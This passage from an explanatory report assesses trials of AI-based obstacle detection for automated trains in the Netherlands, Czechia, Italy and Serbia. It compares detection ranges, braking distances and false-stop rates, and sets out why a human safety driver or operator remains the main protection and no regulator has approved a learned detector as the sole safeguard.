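The stereo camera used in the moving tests found people consistently up to 50 m away, which is plenty in the yard but too little at 40 km/h, the limit in stations. On the main line the runs reached at least 80 km/h, and Braakman and colleagues mention speeds of up to 125 km/h elsewhere. If the camera had found a person 50 m ahead at 80 km/h, the train would still have been doing about 75 km/h when it reached them. The safety driver was therefore the real protection for most of the distance between the two towns. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h for the rest of the route.

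The team trained the network on 8,835 images and checked it on another 600. Both sets came from the trial's own recordings, so the check is weak evidence of how well the network would work on another line. The team ranked missing an obstacle that could damage the train as a worse error than missing a person. That ranking may be defensible in a yard where only trained staff walk, but it is hard to defend on a line that children can reach.

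Braakman and colleagues say they ran the tests under "happy flow" conditions, meaning that nobody deliberately introduced faults or emergencies. They conclude that the demonstrator is not a GoA4 system ready for operation.

### Passengers behind an automatic railcar in Czechia

The Czech trial comes closer to ordinary service. The signalling company AŽD owns the line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. There it runs EDITA, a 1976 diesel railcar that it rebuilt as a test vehicle. The railcar has no passenger seats, so it runs as part of a regular passenger train. According to RailTarget, commercial operation began on 5 April 2025.

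According to Kampík's *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* (2026), the detector uses neural networks to interpret data from two cameras with different focal lengths, two lidars and an infrared camera at each end of the vehicle. He calls it a system to replace the driver's eyes.

By early October 2025, EDITA had covered more than 3,000 km with passengers, at up to 60 km/h. According to AŽD, it stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe that ran beside the train before crossing the track, and a car that ignored the stop signal at a level crossing. The company's chief executive, Zdeněk Chrdle, considers this proof that the technology works.

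The stops are encouraging because nobody staged them, and because sheep and hares behave less predictably than a mannequin. But a list of stops includes only the detector's successes. It would leave out a deer that the detector missed but that jumped clear in time. AŽD also gives no detection distances, which matter because a train with the brake values used earlier needs about 230 m to stop from 60 km/h. Stopping for sheep standing 300 m away is much stronger evidence than stopping after the sheep have scattered.

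EDITA reportedly made no needless stops in 3,000 km, which would have taken 75 hours at an average of 40 km/h. That record would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly one false stop in 25 hours. This is a decent start for a prototype, but the true rate could still be the one stop in 28 hours that earlier looked like a nuisance for an operator.

The first journey with passengers showed that the operator on board was still responsible for safety. Expats.cz's *Czechia's first driverless passenger train takes to the railways* reports that he monitors the systems, works the doors and presses the vigilance button that regulation requires. When he forgot the button while explaining the system to reporters, the train stopped automatically.

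AŽD (2026) describes EDITA as running in GoA3 mode in regular passenger service. This is a fair description of the technology, because the system drives the train and monitors the track. But an operator supervises it from the cab, which GoA3 normally does not require, so the trial gives no evidence that an authority would accept the detector alone.

### The R2DATO tests on the Czech line

In 2026 the same line hosted R2DATO's regional trial, with equipment from several suppliers. Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) includes scenarios in which the train reacts to an obstacle, encounters livestock on or near the track, sounds its horn or slows down in poor visibility. The main goal was to confirm that the functions developed in the project had been implemented.

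By April, the partners had completed the trials successfully, according to Kampík. On the second day of the project's final conference in June, AŽD, Alstom and Wabtec ran an automatic train in front of about 80 railway experts. AŽD's *Czech Republic at the Centre of European Rail Innovation* states that the main objective was to show that technologies from different suppliers work together.

That result matters to a railway that wants to buy from more than one company, but it has little bearing on how reliably the detectors find people. Neither account gives the number of obstacles, the detection distances or any failures.

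AŽD also supplements onboard detection with a separate system at one level crossing, which monitors the whole danger zone in three dimensions and detects an obstacle in under 0.6 seconds. The signalling then limits the train to 10 km/h before the crossing. With the usual brake values, a train at that speed stops in about 11 m, so even a short-range onboard detector has a good chance of preventing a collision. The warning also reaches the train before the crossing comes into view, for instance around a curve. This approach works where people are expected to cross, but equipping the whole line would be much harder.

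### Bologna and an earlier trial in Serbia

R2DATO's Italian tests took place in February and March 2026 at Bologna San Donato, on a closed 5,759 m ring where test trains do not interfere with commercial traffic. The train was a hybrid Blues from Trenitalia. According to FS News, published by the railway group that ran the tests, they covered automatic driving, remote driving and obstacle detection with supervised braking. Ferrovie.it's *A Bologna San Donato testata la marcia automatica dei treni* (2026) adds that the site was protected and staff were present at all times.

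According to both accounts, the system can brake for an obstacle. Neither identifies the obstacles, gives a detection distance, reports a failure or specifies the type of software in the detector. The Bologna trial therefore provides a working demonstration but almost no evidence for estimating the miss rate.

An older project, SMART2, claimed a far longer range than the Dutch trial measured. It tested its prototype on 5 km of track in Serbia, with obstacles such as a bicycle on a level crossing and a fallen tree. According to CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, the system could detect obstacles well over two kilometres away. Only one of its three parts was on the train, and the other two stood at selected places along the track. A sensor beside a level crossing can be close to the bicycle while the train is still two kilometres away, so the figure does not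 show that an on-board camera can detect obstacles at that range.

### Uses closer to regular service

Some automated trains are already in daily use, and others are on order. They handle the risk of people on the track in different ways, and most do not rely on a learned detector for the final decision.

Driver-assistance products are the easiest to introduce. Bosch Engineering, for example, lists assistance systems and low-speed automation as steps towards automation at higher speeds. An assistance system warns the driver of obstacles, but the driver remains responsible for looking out. If the system misses someone, the driver may still react, unless months of reliable warnings have made the driver less attentive.

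RemODtrAIn combines remote driving with AI detection in depots. Here too a person drives the train, but from a desk, and the detector supports them. Low speeds help, as they did in Enschede. But the Dutch remote-driving tests showed that a driver who sees the track only through cameras can miss things that would be obvious from the cab.

Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains in Australia rely on their desert line being remote, so they are a poor precedent for a regional railway that passes schools and back gardens.

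In Japan, JR Kyushu has run automatic passenger trains on the Kashii line since 2024. An attendant without a full driver's licence sits in the front cab and can stop the train in an emergency. This arrangement, which the Japanese call GoA2.5, saves the cost of training a driver but still has a person watching the track.

The Danish operator DSB has ordered 226 GoA4 trains for Copenhagen's S-train network, the largest step towards driverless suburban trains in Europe. The network has no level crossings and is largely separate from other railways, so much of the protection can come from keeping people and vehicles off the track. The trains are due in the 2030s, but the Danish authority will still have to decide whether the whole arrangement is safe without staff on board.

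| Use | Role of a learned detector | Main protection for people on the track |
|---|---|---|
| AutomatedTrain's Mireo | None planned in safety functions | Conventional detection, protected site, safety driver |
| Dutch R2DATO runs | Can brake the train | Safety driver |
| EDITA in Czechia | Can brake the train | Operator on board |
| Bologna | Not published | Closed ring, staff |
| Driver assistance | Warns the driver | Driver |
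| RemODtrAIn | Supports the remote driver | Remote driver |
| Rio Tinto | No on-board detection needed | Remote location |
| Kashii line | No safety responsibility | Attendant in the front cab |
| Copenhagen | Not yet in service | Separate tracks, further measures subject to approval |

### Approval status in December 2026

By December 2026, none of these projects had reported that a regulator had approved a learned detector as the only safeguard on an open line.

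For the European trials, this is fairly strong evidence, because a manufacturer with such an approval would have every reason to announce it. The companies describe approval or commercial operation as still to come. Siemens says it is preparing for the later approval of its technologies. AŽD is working towards commercial operations from 2029, according to Jackson, in *Research*. It also wants fully autonomous daily service on a second Czech line by 2030. The assessors of safe.trAIn examined a learned detector in more depth than anyone in these trials did, and found it unfit for its intended use.

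The evidence for the rest of the world is much weaker, because these projects are mainly European and their reports would not necessarily mention an approval in China or India. Approvals can also be hard to recognise. Where an authority authorises a whole train, as in France, the published decision need not show that the train carries a neural network or what would happen if the network failed. Private yards and industrial railways may come under different rules. No such approval is known from the main European programmes, but one may exist somewhere.
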